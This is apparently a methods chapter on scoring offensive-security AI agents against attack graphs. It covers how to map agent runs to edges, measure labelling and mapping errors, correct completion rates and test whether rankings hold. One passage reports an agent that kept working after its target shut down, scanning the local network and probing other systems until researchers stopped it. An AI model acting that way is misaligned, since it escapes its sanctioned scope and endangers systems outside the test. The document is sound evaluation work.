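When several edges are undetermined, the evaluator should combine only readings that form a possible route. Suppose the logs don't show whether the agent completed e3, or whether it took e4 or e5. Treating these two questions separately allows e4 without e3, which isn't a route. The possible routes are e1, e3, e4, e6 and e1, e5, e6. If an off-graph step could also explain the gain, the evaluator has to say that the range holds only if the agent stayed on the graph.

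If some runs have a range of possible scores, the average does too. Suppose an agent reaches the goal in ten runs. Six used e5 and have a settled score of 1.0, two used e4 and have a settled score of 0.75, and two could be either, like the second row of the table. The lowest possible average is (6 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.75) / 10 = 0.90, and the highest is (8 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.75) / 10 = 0.95. The agent used e4 in two to four runs. If a second agent has a settled average of 0.85, the first did better even at its lowest possible average. If the second agent's average is 0.92, the records aren't enough to tell which did better.

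This range reflects gaps in the records, so it isn't a confidence interval, and more runs with the same gaps won't narrow it. It also leaves out the variation between runs, which can be large and which the evaluator should report separately. For example, GPT-5.5's average of 31.7% on AgentCyberRange's internal machines rises to 43.9% if a success in any of three attempts counts.

If the evidence supports assigning probabilities, the evaluator can add a best estimate. With a 0.75 probability of e4, the second run in the table has an expected path score of 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.81. The range should still appear beside the estimate, because the estimate depends on the chosen priors and likelihoods.

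### Confirming an off-graph step

An off-graph step needs at least as much evidence as an ordinary edge, since nobody tested it before the run.

1. Show the gain in access from the target's own records, using the same standard as for other edges.
2. Check that no existing edge explains it, whatever tool the agent used.
3. Reduce the agent's commands to the shortest script that gains the access, and run it several times on a restored network.
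4. Remove the suspected weakness and run the script again. If it still works, the evaluator has misidentified the step.

Agents found unlisted flaws in AgentCyberRange, some already publicly known and others new. Automatic tests can't fully replace the manual checks that Liu and colleagues made, because somebody has to judge whether two findings are the same flaw.

An agent can also take steps outside the test environment, which don't belong in the graph. In one run by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, the agent kept working after the target machine shut down. It scanned the local network and began probing other systems before the researchers stopped it. An evaluator should report such behaviour as a safety incident, without changing the path score.

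### Fixed and amended graphs

Suppose the web server again holds a forgotten script with the file server's administrator password, but this time the service account can read it. An agent enters by e1, finds the script and uses the password to log in to the file server. The evaluator confirms the step and adds it to the graph as e7, from W to G. The shortest route now has two edges, so the scores of earlier runs change even though the agents did nothing different.

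| Route | Original graph | Graph with e7 |
|---|---|---|
| e1, e5, e6 | 3/3 = 1.0 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| e1, e3, e4, e6 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| e1, e7 | No valid score (the formula gives 1.5) | 2/2 = 1.0 |

Keeping the graph fixed lets evaluators compare scores from different months. Huang and colleagues let their attacker adapt during testing but hold the tasks, objectives and checks constant, so that they can compare adaptive and non-adaptive attacks fairly. Qin and colleagues write their checklists before seeing any run, partly so that nobody can tailor a checklist to a particular run. Amending a graph after a run weakens that protection. Evaluators tend to look harder at surprising successes, so the routes taken by the agents they study most closely are the most likely to be added to the graph.

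Amending the graph matters because the path score compares the agent's route with the shortest one, which the original graph lacks. Without the change, an agent that found the better route would have no score, while one that missed it would have a perfect score. Stevanovic and Wachter similarly warn that, when attack graphs guide agents, restricting the rules to a task's known solution could stop agents from exploring other attacks that work. They also suggest using graphs as guardrails that confine an agent to known paths, but doing so during a test would prevent the off-graph steps that reveal what the graph lacks.

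A workable compromise is to freeze the graph for one round of testing, amend it between rounds and number each version. For the round in which e7 appeared, the evaluator reports the scores from both versions and lists the runs that used it. The amended scores are better for judging how direct a route was, and the original scores are useful for comparison with published results, provided the evaluator states how many runs couldn't be scored on the original graph.

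Rescoring the earlier runs requires mapping them again, not just dividing by the new shortest route. Without e7 in the graph, the mapper may have explained an agent's administrator session on the file server by assuming that the agent completed e5 and e6. If the earlier runs didn't keep the file server's login log, nobody can tell whether those agents used the script, so their scores under the new graph become ranges. A run with an assumed route of e1, e5 and e6 would score between 0.67 and 1.0.

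The evaluator could also delete the script and keep the original graph for future runs. This restores the intended test but changes the network. Agents that spent time on the script worked under different conditions, so the evaluator should repeat some earlier runs on the repaired network before comparing earlier and later results.

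## Measuring mapping errors and their effect on path scores

A score range covers only the edges the mapper left undetermined. The mapper can also mislabel an edge as taken or not taken, and its output doesn't show these errors. To measure how often they occur, the evaluator needs a sample of runs with more reliable labels than the mapper's.

### Labelling a sample by hand

Two people who know the network independently label the same runs. They decide whether the agent took each of the six edges in each run, using the success conditions and every record the evaluator has. They shouldn't see the mapper's verdicts, because accepting a verdict is easier than looking for evidence against it. They also shouldn't know which agent produced the run, so the evaluator first removes the names of the model and the harness from the transcript.

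The evaluator should draw runs at random from every agent and include runs that failed. A sample of successful runs would contain few false credits, since an agent that reached the file server took most of the edges the mapper recorded.

The two people calculate how often they agree before they discuss anything. Suppose they have labelled e3 in 200 runs.

| | Second person: taken | Second person: not taken |
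|---|---|---|
| First person: taken | 90 | 10 |
| First person: not taken | 14 | 86 |

They agree on 176 runs, or 88%, but some of that agreement would occur even if both were guessing. The first person marked e3 as taken in 50% of the runs and the second in 52%. By chance, both would say "taken" in 0.50 × 0.52 = 26% of runs and "not taken" in 0.50 × 0.48 = 24%, a total of 50%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that they covered:

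κ = (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for edges that agents rarely take. Suppose both people mark e4 as taken in the same 4 of 200 runs, each marks it in 4 more runs where the other doesn't, and both mark it as not taken in the remaining 188. They agree on 96% of the runs, but chance agreement is already 92.3%, so kappa is only 0.48. The low value is appropriate because they disagree on 8 of the 12 runs in which at least one of them marked the edge as taken.

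Low agreement often means that the success condition is unclear. If most of the disputes concern one edge, the evaluator should rewrite its condition and have the two people label a fresh sample. Otherwise the two people discuss their disagreements, a third person decides any that remain, and the resulting labels become the reference. The reference will still contain mistakes. If it mislabels 5% of the edges, a perfect mapper will appear to mislabel 5% of them.

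This limit also affects language models that act as judges. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models find attacks in operating system logs. They used one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score from 1 to 5 the explanations that all five gave for their correct findings. As a check, two of the researchers graded 30 explanations by hand. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.409 between the two researchers and 0.575 between the judge and their consensus.

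Anand and colleagues conclude that the judge is reasonably reliable. But they used only 30 explanations and two people, who agreed moderately, so the figures mainly show that the judge was about as consistent as the people were. The judge also graded its own explanations, though it didn't rank them first on any task.

The grades were within one point of each other 93.3% of the time, but that is easy when the average grades lie between 3.8 and 4.6. The 85% agreement for PentestJudge and the kappa of about 0.90 for ATOBench come from other networks and questions, so they can't replace a local sample either.

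### Precision and recall for each edge

Using the reference, the evaluator can calculate recall and precision for each edge. Recall is the share of the agent's actual uses of the edge that the mapper recorded. Precision is the share of the mapper's records of the edge that are correct. A missed edge lowers recall, and a false credit lowers precision. A swapped edge lowers the recall of the edge the agent used and the precision of the edge credited instead.

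For parallel edges, the evaluator should print the full table of verdicts. This table covers the step to the database server in 200 invented runs.

| What the agent did | Mapper: e4 | Mapper: e5 | Mapper: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took e4 (key) | 32 | 6 | 2 | 40 |
| Took e5 (password) | 3 | 54 | 3 | 60 |
| Took neither | 1 | 4 | 95 | 100 |

The mapper recorded access to D in 95 of the 100 runs that had it, a recall of 0.95. Its recall for e4, the key edge, is only 32/40 = 0.80. In six of the eight runs it missed, it credited the password instead. Its precision for e4 is 32/36 = 0.89. An evaluator who reported only the recall for D would overstate how well the mapper tells the two edges apart.

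Precision also depends on how often agents take the edge. Suppose a mapper credits an edge in 90% of the runs that include it and in 5% of the runs that don't. If half the runs include the edge, 95% of the mapper's credits are right, but if only one run in twenty does, 49% are. The evaluator therefore can't assume that precision measured on strong agents holds for a weak one, which will usually take the edge less often.

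The study by Anand and colleagues contains an extreme case of a low false positive rate with low precision. One task was to find lateral movement, meaning steps from one machine to another, like e4 and e5. On logs from a public exercise, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 7 of 19 such steps and made 30 false reports. Because the logs had 61,121 lines, the false positive rate was only 0.05%, but just 7 of the model's 37 reports were right, a precision of 19%. An evaluator should count errors per candidate edge, because almost any mapper will look accurate when the denominator is every line in the log.

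Nineteen false reports each came from at least four of the five models, and 18 of these relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks. For example, two models treated a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as evidence of an attack. A mapper that made the same mistake might credit e3 because an agent had named a script "get_root". The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Most errors weren't shared, however. About 350 false reports came from only one or two of the five models, so Anand and colleagues suggest combining several models to remove them. That could reduce false credits, but a majority vote would also discard true steps that only one model had found.

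### How many labelled edges are enough

The number of examples needed depends on the recall the evaluator expects, p, and the margin of error they will accept, d. For a 95% confidence interval, a standard approximation is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

To measure a recall near 0.90 to within 5 points at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 139 runs in which the agent truly took the edge (n = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 138.3). If agents take e4 in one run out of five, the two people would have to label about 700 runs to find that many.

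The evaluator can label fewer runs overall by oversampling those in which e4 is plausible, such as runs with both a root process and a database login, and then weighting the results to match the full set. The mapper's output is a poor basis for choosing runs, because a sample of edges it recorded contains none of the edges it missed.

Smaller samples are still useful if the evaluator reports the interval. The recall of 0.80 for e4 in the table above is based on 40 runs, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.68 and 0.92. A perfect result needs the same caution, because a mapper that misses 14% of edges will still find every edge in about 5% of 20-edge samples.

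By this standard, many published comparisons use too few examples. Most attack tasks in the study by Anand and colleagues have five examples or fewer, so a single step changes a model's recall by 20 points or more. Even for lateral movement, which has 19 examples, the best model found seven (37%), with a confidence interval of about 15% to 59%. The next model found six, and that difference is too small to show that either model is better.

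The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. If 139 examples come from ten agents that each repeat one exploit, the sample covers at most ten exploits. It is better to sample from many runs and several agents, and to calculate the interval by resampling whole runs so that edges from the same run stay together.

### Labels in existing datasets

The available labelled datasets are more useful for showing how labels go wrong than for sparing an evaluator the slow work of labelling hundreds of runs.

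In *Battle Ground*, Savin, Asseri and colleagues (2023) recorded the keystrokes of ten members of a university hacking team during a one-hour game. The players typed 2,994 commands. The researchers wrote a tool to help label these with ATT&CK techniques, but they had not finished labeling when they published. They also hadn't recorded what the players were trying to do, and they acknowledge that interviewing the players or asking them to think aloud would have let them validate the labels. Evaluators of AI agents have an advantage here, because a transcript often includes the agent's stated plan for each command.

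In *LMDG*, Mabrouk, Hatem and colleagues (2025) did not have to infer intent because they controlled the attacks, running 35 of them with Caldera on a network of 25 virtual machines. For each step, a file lists the process ID of the Caldera agent, the start and end times, and whether the step succeeded. A program finds all processes descended from that agent within the time window and labels their log entries with the step. This is more precise than the older practice of labelling everything that happened during an attack as malicious, which also mislabels the ordinary activity of other users.

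Mabrouk and colleagues call this the most accurate automatic method, but they support the claim with a qualitative comparison and leave quantitative checks to later work. They also note that it requires the process IDs of the attack software, which an AI agent that breaks in with its own script doesn't provide.

If these labels were used to test a mapper that also relies on process lineage, the mapper would appear more accurate than it is, because it would miss the same events as the labels. In the example network, neither would connect e6 to the agent.

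A written timeline of an attack isn't enough to label the log entries. Anand and colleagues took 16 of their attack scenarios from OpTC, a large public set of logs from an exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The times in the official account of the attacks often differed from those in the logs by several seconds, so three researchers had to search near each reported time for process numbers, addresses, file names and other identifiers to find the matching entries. An evaluator who keeps a diary of scripted attacks will face the same problem unless the script also saves those identifiers.

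Data from human attackers is more varied than data from scripts. Berady, Jaume and colleagues (2022) set out to retrace attack campaigns from recorded data. Their *PWNJUTSU* dataset contains system logs and network traffic from 22 professional attackers, each working on a separate copy of the same vulnerable network. Having many people attack identical targets is a good way to test a mapper, but 22 attackers give at most 22 first uses of any edge. With 22 first uses and a recall near 0.90, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points.

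*Étude approfondie des jeux de données d'attaque* (Kilian, Viet Triem Tong and Lalande, 2025) describes CasinoLimit, a larger dataset in which 113 teams attacked separate copies of a four-machine network. Rules matched log entries to ATT&CK techniques, a junior analyst reviewed the results, and a senior analyst confirmed them. Each reviewer could see the previous answer, so the reviews weren't independent, and the paper gives no agreement rate.

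Kilian and colleagues know of only one route to the goal in the network, so the data can't be used to test whether a mapper can distinguish parallel edges. There was also no traffic from ordinary users, which they say made labelling easier and which would make false credits rarer than on a busy network. The route has two published versions, each with seven steps. The description in Fraunhofer FKIE's *CasinoLimit* includes data deletion, while the researchers' own list has an extra remote login instead.

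Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, also publishes one label with the log entries it was based on. A player had only requested a list of the commands the account was allowed to run as another user, and the analysts correctly labelled this as looking up permissions. The entries look very like e3 because they show a program that started in the player's ordinary session, ran with root's rights and successfully opened the system's file of password hashes. The program that lists the allowed commands always runs with root's rights. An evaluator should add this case to the near misses for e3.

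A mapper that does well on human data may do badly on data from AI agents. More than half of the CasinoLimit teams used the scanner Nmap, whose output has a familiar format, whereas agents in AgentCyberRange worked mostly through curl and Python. The evaluator can use human data to find faults in a mapper, but should measure the mapper's error rates on runs by the agents under test.

### The dispute over DARPA labels

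The choice of reference labels can matter a lot, and researchers who test intrusion detectors have argued about it for years. Many of them use recordings from DARPA's Transparent Computing programme. *ORCHID* (2024) explains that these recordings come with written descriptions of the attacks but no labels, so each group has had to decide which processes and files to count as malicious.

*MAGIC* (Jia, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reports a precision of 97.26% for its detector. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) scored the same alarms from that detector on one of the recordings, CADETS, against two published lists of malicious items. Precision was 94.4% with the list from a detector called ThreaTrace and below 0.1% with the list from another, Orthrus.

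They then used two methods to score the 994 alarms that ThreaTrace itself raised on the same recording. Strict scoring counts an alarm as correct only if the flagged item is on the list. Neighbourhood credit also counts a listed item as detected if it is within two links of an alarm, and ignores false alarms within two links of a listed item.

| List of malicious items | Items on the list | Strict precision | Precision with neighbourhood credit |
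|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 12,852 | 7/994 = 0.7% | 12,847/13,690 = 93.8% |
| Orthrus | 46 | 9/994 = 0.9% | 26/704 = 3.7% |

Even with ThreaTrace's own list, only seven of the alarms were correct. The high figure comes from the counting method. Changing the list also has opposite effects under the two methods, so published precisions would be comparable only if everyone used the same list and counted in the same way.

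Moon and colleagues don't say which list is right, but the short one has known gaps. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) compared the Orthrus labels with DARPA's reports and found that several documented attacks were missing, including a phishing email with a malicious attachment. It added the missing items and left the original labels unchanged.

Neighbourhood credit can also raise a mapper's measured recall. The mapper in the earlier table has a recall of 0.95 for the step to the database server if the evaluator accepts any edge into D, but its recall for e4 is 0.80 if the evaluator requires the correct edge. Both figures are valid, but only the second supports a claim that an agent used a stolen key.

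Moon and colleagues also found that four released detectors had some settings tuned on the test labels. When they removed this advantage in one set of experiments, a score that combines precision with the share of attacks detected fell by 0.16 to 0.33, but the ranking of the detectors stayed the same.

Evaluators can easily make the mistake of testing a mapper on the same runs they used to improve its prompt. Anand and colleagues improved their prompts after studying false reports from some of their laboratory scenarios, then included those scenarios in the results. Their OpTC scenarios give a fairer test because they weren't used to improve the prompts. An evaluator should use one part of the labelled runs to improve the mapper and keep the rest for a single final measurement.

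### How edge errors become route errors

A mapper has to recognise every edge to reconstruct a route. If it recognises each one with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent, it recognises all four edges of the key route in 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of runs.

| Chance of recognising each edge | Three-edge route fully recognised | Four-edge route fully recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 96% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 81% |
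| 0.90 | 73% | 66% |
| 0.80 | 51% | 41% |

Suppose two agents both complete the key route in every run. The first uses public toolkits, and the mapper recognises 95% of its edges. The second writes its own scripts, and the mapper recognises only 80%. If the evaluator counts only fully recognised routes, the first agent appears to succeed in 81% of its runs and the second in 41%, a 40-point gap caused entirely by mapping errors.

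These figures change if errors occur together. Suppose a log fails in 20% of the second agent's runs, and the mapper misses all four edges each time. It would then recognise the full route in 80% of runs. If it missed the same share of edges overall but never more than one per run, it would recognise the full route in only 20%. Because average recall per edge is 80% in both cases, the evaluator should count fully recognised routes in the labelled sample directly and use the multiplication only as a rough guide.

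False credits build up in a similar way, but with the number of failed attempts. If the mapper wrongly credits 1% of failed attempts, an agent that makes 20 failed attempts at an edge has an 18% chance of at least one false credit. An agent that tries everything will therefore be falsely credited with more edges than one that plans carefully.

The effect of a single error on the path score depends on which edge it concerns and on how the evaluator treats gaps.

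| Error | True route | True score | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| e2 recorded as e1 | e2, e5, e6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| e4 recorded as e5 | e1, e3, e4, e6 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| e5 recorded as e4, in a run where the agent also became root | e1, e5, e6 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| False credit for e3, if the evaluator counts every completed edge | e1, e5, e6 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Missed e3, if the evaluator counts only the recorded edges | e1, e3, e4, e6 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
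| Missed e6 | e1, e5, e6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| False credit for e6 | Stopped at D | 0 | 1.0 |

Errors on e6 matter by far the most, because they determine whether the run has a score at all. A secret that only the file server's administrator can read is therefore worth adding. Missing e3 gives the run a better score than its true route would. An evaluator who checked that the recorded edges form a route would notice that e4 has no source and could restore the missing step.

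Swaps partly cancel out over many runs. Suppose an agent becomes root and reaches the goal in every run, and logs in with the stolen key in 60% of runs and with the password in 40%. Its true average score is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.85. If the mapper records 20% of the key logins as password logins and 5% of the password logins as key logins, it finds key logins in 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 50% of runs. The average score becomes 0.875, only slightly too high, but the report on the agent's skills understates how often the agent used the stolen key by 10 percentage points.

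### Correcting a completion rate

If the evaluator knows how often the mapper errs, they can correct the share of runs in which an agent appears to complete an edge. Two figures are necessary. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of the runs without the edge in which the mapper rightly recorded nothing. The observed rate mixes true and false credits:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

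Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 0.40, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimate is (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.85 ≈ 0.41. The correction is small because the missed edges and false credits nearly cancel. It is larger when the observed rate is much higher or lower, so 0.80 becomes 0.88 and 0.10 becomes 0.06. For the key logins above, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the formula corrects the observed 50% to the true 60%.

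The corrected figure of 0.41 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.53 if the uncorrected 0.40 comes from 100 runs and the evaluator measured sensitivity and specificity on 139 labelled runs each. Most of that width comes from having only 100 runs, so more labelling would narrow it very little.

The correction formula fails when the mapper's error rates differ between agents and the evaluator uses an average. Suppose two agents both complete an edge in half their runs. The mapper has a specificity of 0.95 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.70 for the agent that writes its own scripts and 0.95 for the other. The observed rates are 0.375 and 0.50. With the average sensitivity of 0.825, the corrected rates are 0.42 and 0.58, so the correction widens the gap between two agents that complete the edge equally often. With each agent's own sensitivity, both corrected rates are 0.50.

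An evaluator might estimate how often an agent completes a whole route by correcting the rate for each edge separately and multiplying the results. If the errors are correlated, for example because a lost log hides e1 and e3 in the same runs, the product will be wrong even when each corrected rate is right. The evaluator should instead treat the whole route as one event, with its own sensitivity and specificity.

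The estimate can come out negative, which is impossible for a true rate. This happens, for example, with an observed rate of 0.03 and a specificity of 0.95. It suggests that the mapper wrongly credits steps less often on this agent than it did on the labelled sample, or that chance played a part. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in either figure change the estimate greatly and the mapper needs replacing.

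The correction applies only to rates. It can't tell the evaluator which runs have the wrong label, so it doesn't repair any individual route.

### Testing whether the ranking survives

Evaluators usually want to know which agent did better, and a simulation can show whether mapping errors could change the answer.

1. From the labelled sample, estimate how often each kind of record is right, separately for each agent if there are enough examples.
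2. For every run, draw a possible true label for each edge with those probabilities.
3. If the labels don't form a route in the graph, such as e4 without e3, draw that run again.
4. Recalculate every agent's average path score and put the agents in order.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often each order appears.

A simpler method flips the recorded labels at the mapper's error rates. It shows how sensitive the ranking is to noise, but it adds new errors to labels that already contain some, so it doesn't estimate the true ranking.

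In a hypothetical example, agents X and Y each become root and reach the goal in all 20 of their runs. The mapper records 14 password logins and 6 key logins for X, for an average score of 0.925. It records 8 password logins and 12 key logins for Y, for an average of 0.85. If 10% of these records are wrong, X still has the higher average in about 99% of the repetitions.

But if X connects through its own scripts and 40% of its recorded password logins were really key logins, X is ahead in only 52% of the repetitions, Y in 32%, and they tie in 16%. The evaluator would then have no good reason to rank one above the other.

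It also helps to find the error rate at which the order flips. Here, X's expected lead disappears when about 44% of its recorded password logins are wrong. If the labelled sample gives an estimated error rate of 10%, with 20% as the worst plausible case, the mapper's errors are too rare to change the ranking.

Errors that share a cause should be simulated together. If the login log failed in some runs, the evaluator should make one draw per run for whether the log was working, then draw that run's labels based on the result. Drawing each label independently would average out these failures and make the ranking look more reliable than it is.

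The simulation so far leaves out the uncertainty from having only 20 runs per agent. Even with perfect labels, the gap between 14 password logins in 20 runs and 8 in 20 is only about two standard errors. Resampling each agent's runs in every repetition adds this uncertainty to the simulation. Scores can also be wrong while their order is right, as happened when Moon and colleagues removed the detectors' access to test labels, so the evaluator should report how much both the scores and the order change.

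### What a report should disclose

Moon and colleagues ask for three pieces of information that also apply to mappers: what the scorer counts, what information the developers used to choose the reported version, and what input the system actually received.

- The version of the graph, the success conditions, and any changes made to either after the first run.
- The mapper itself, including the model, prompt and rules, and which records it could read.
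- How the evaluator chose the labelled runs, who labelled them, what the labellers could see, and whether anyone used those runs to improve the mapper.
- Agreement between the labellers before discussion, as a table of counts and a kappa for each edge.
- Precision and recall for each edge and each agent, with the number of examples and an interval, plus the full table of verdicts for parallel edges.
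- The rule for matching a recorded edge to a true one, and the treatment of missed edges, impossible routes, undetermined edges and excluded runs.
- Completion rates before and after correction, with the sensitivity and specificity behind them.
- The share of simulated repetitions in which the ranking held, and the assumptions about which errors occur together.

The evaluator should also publish the labels and the mapper's verdicts for each run, along with the logs if they contain nothing dangerous. Moon and colleagues could separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the scoring rule only because the original alarms and both lists still existed. With this material, another evaluator who disagrees about whether a login was e4 or e5 can change the label and recalculate the scores without running the agents again.
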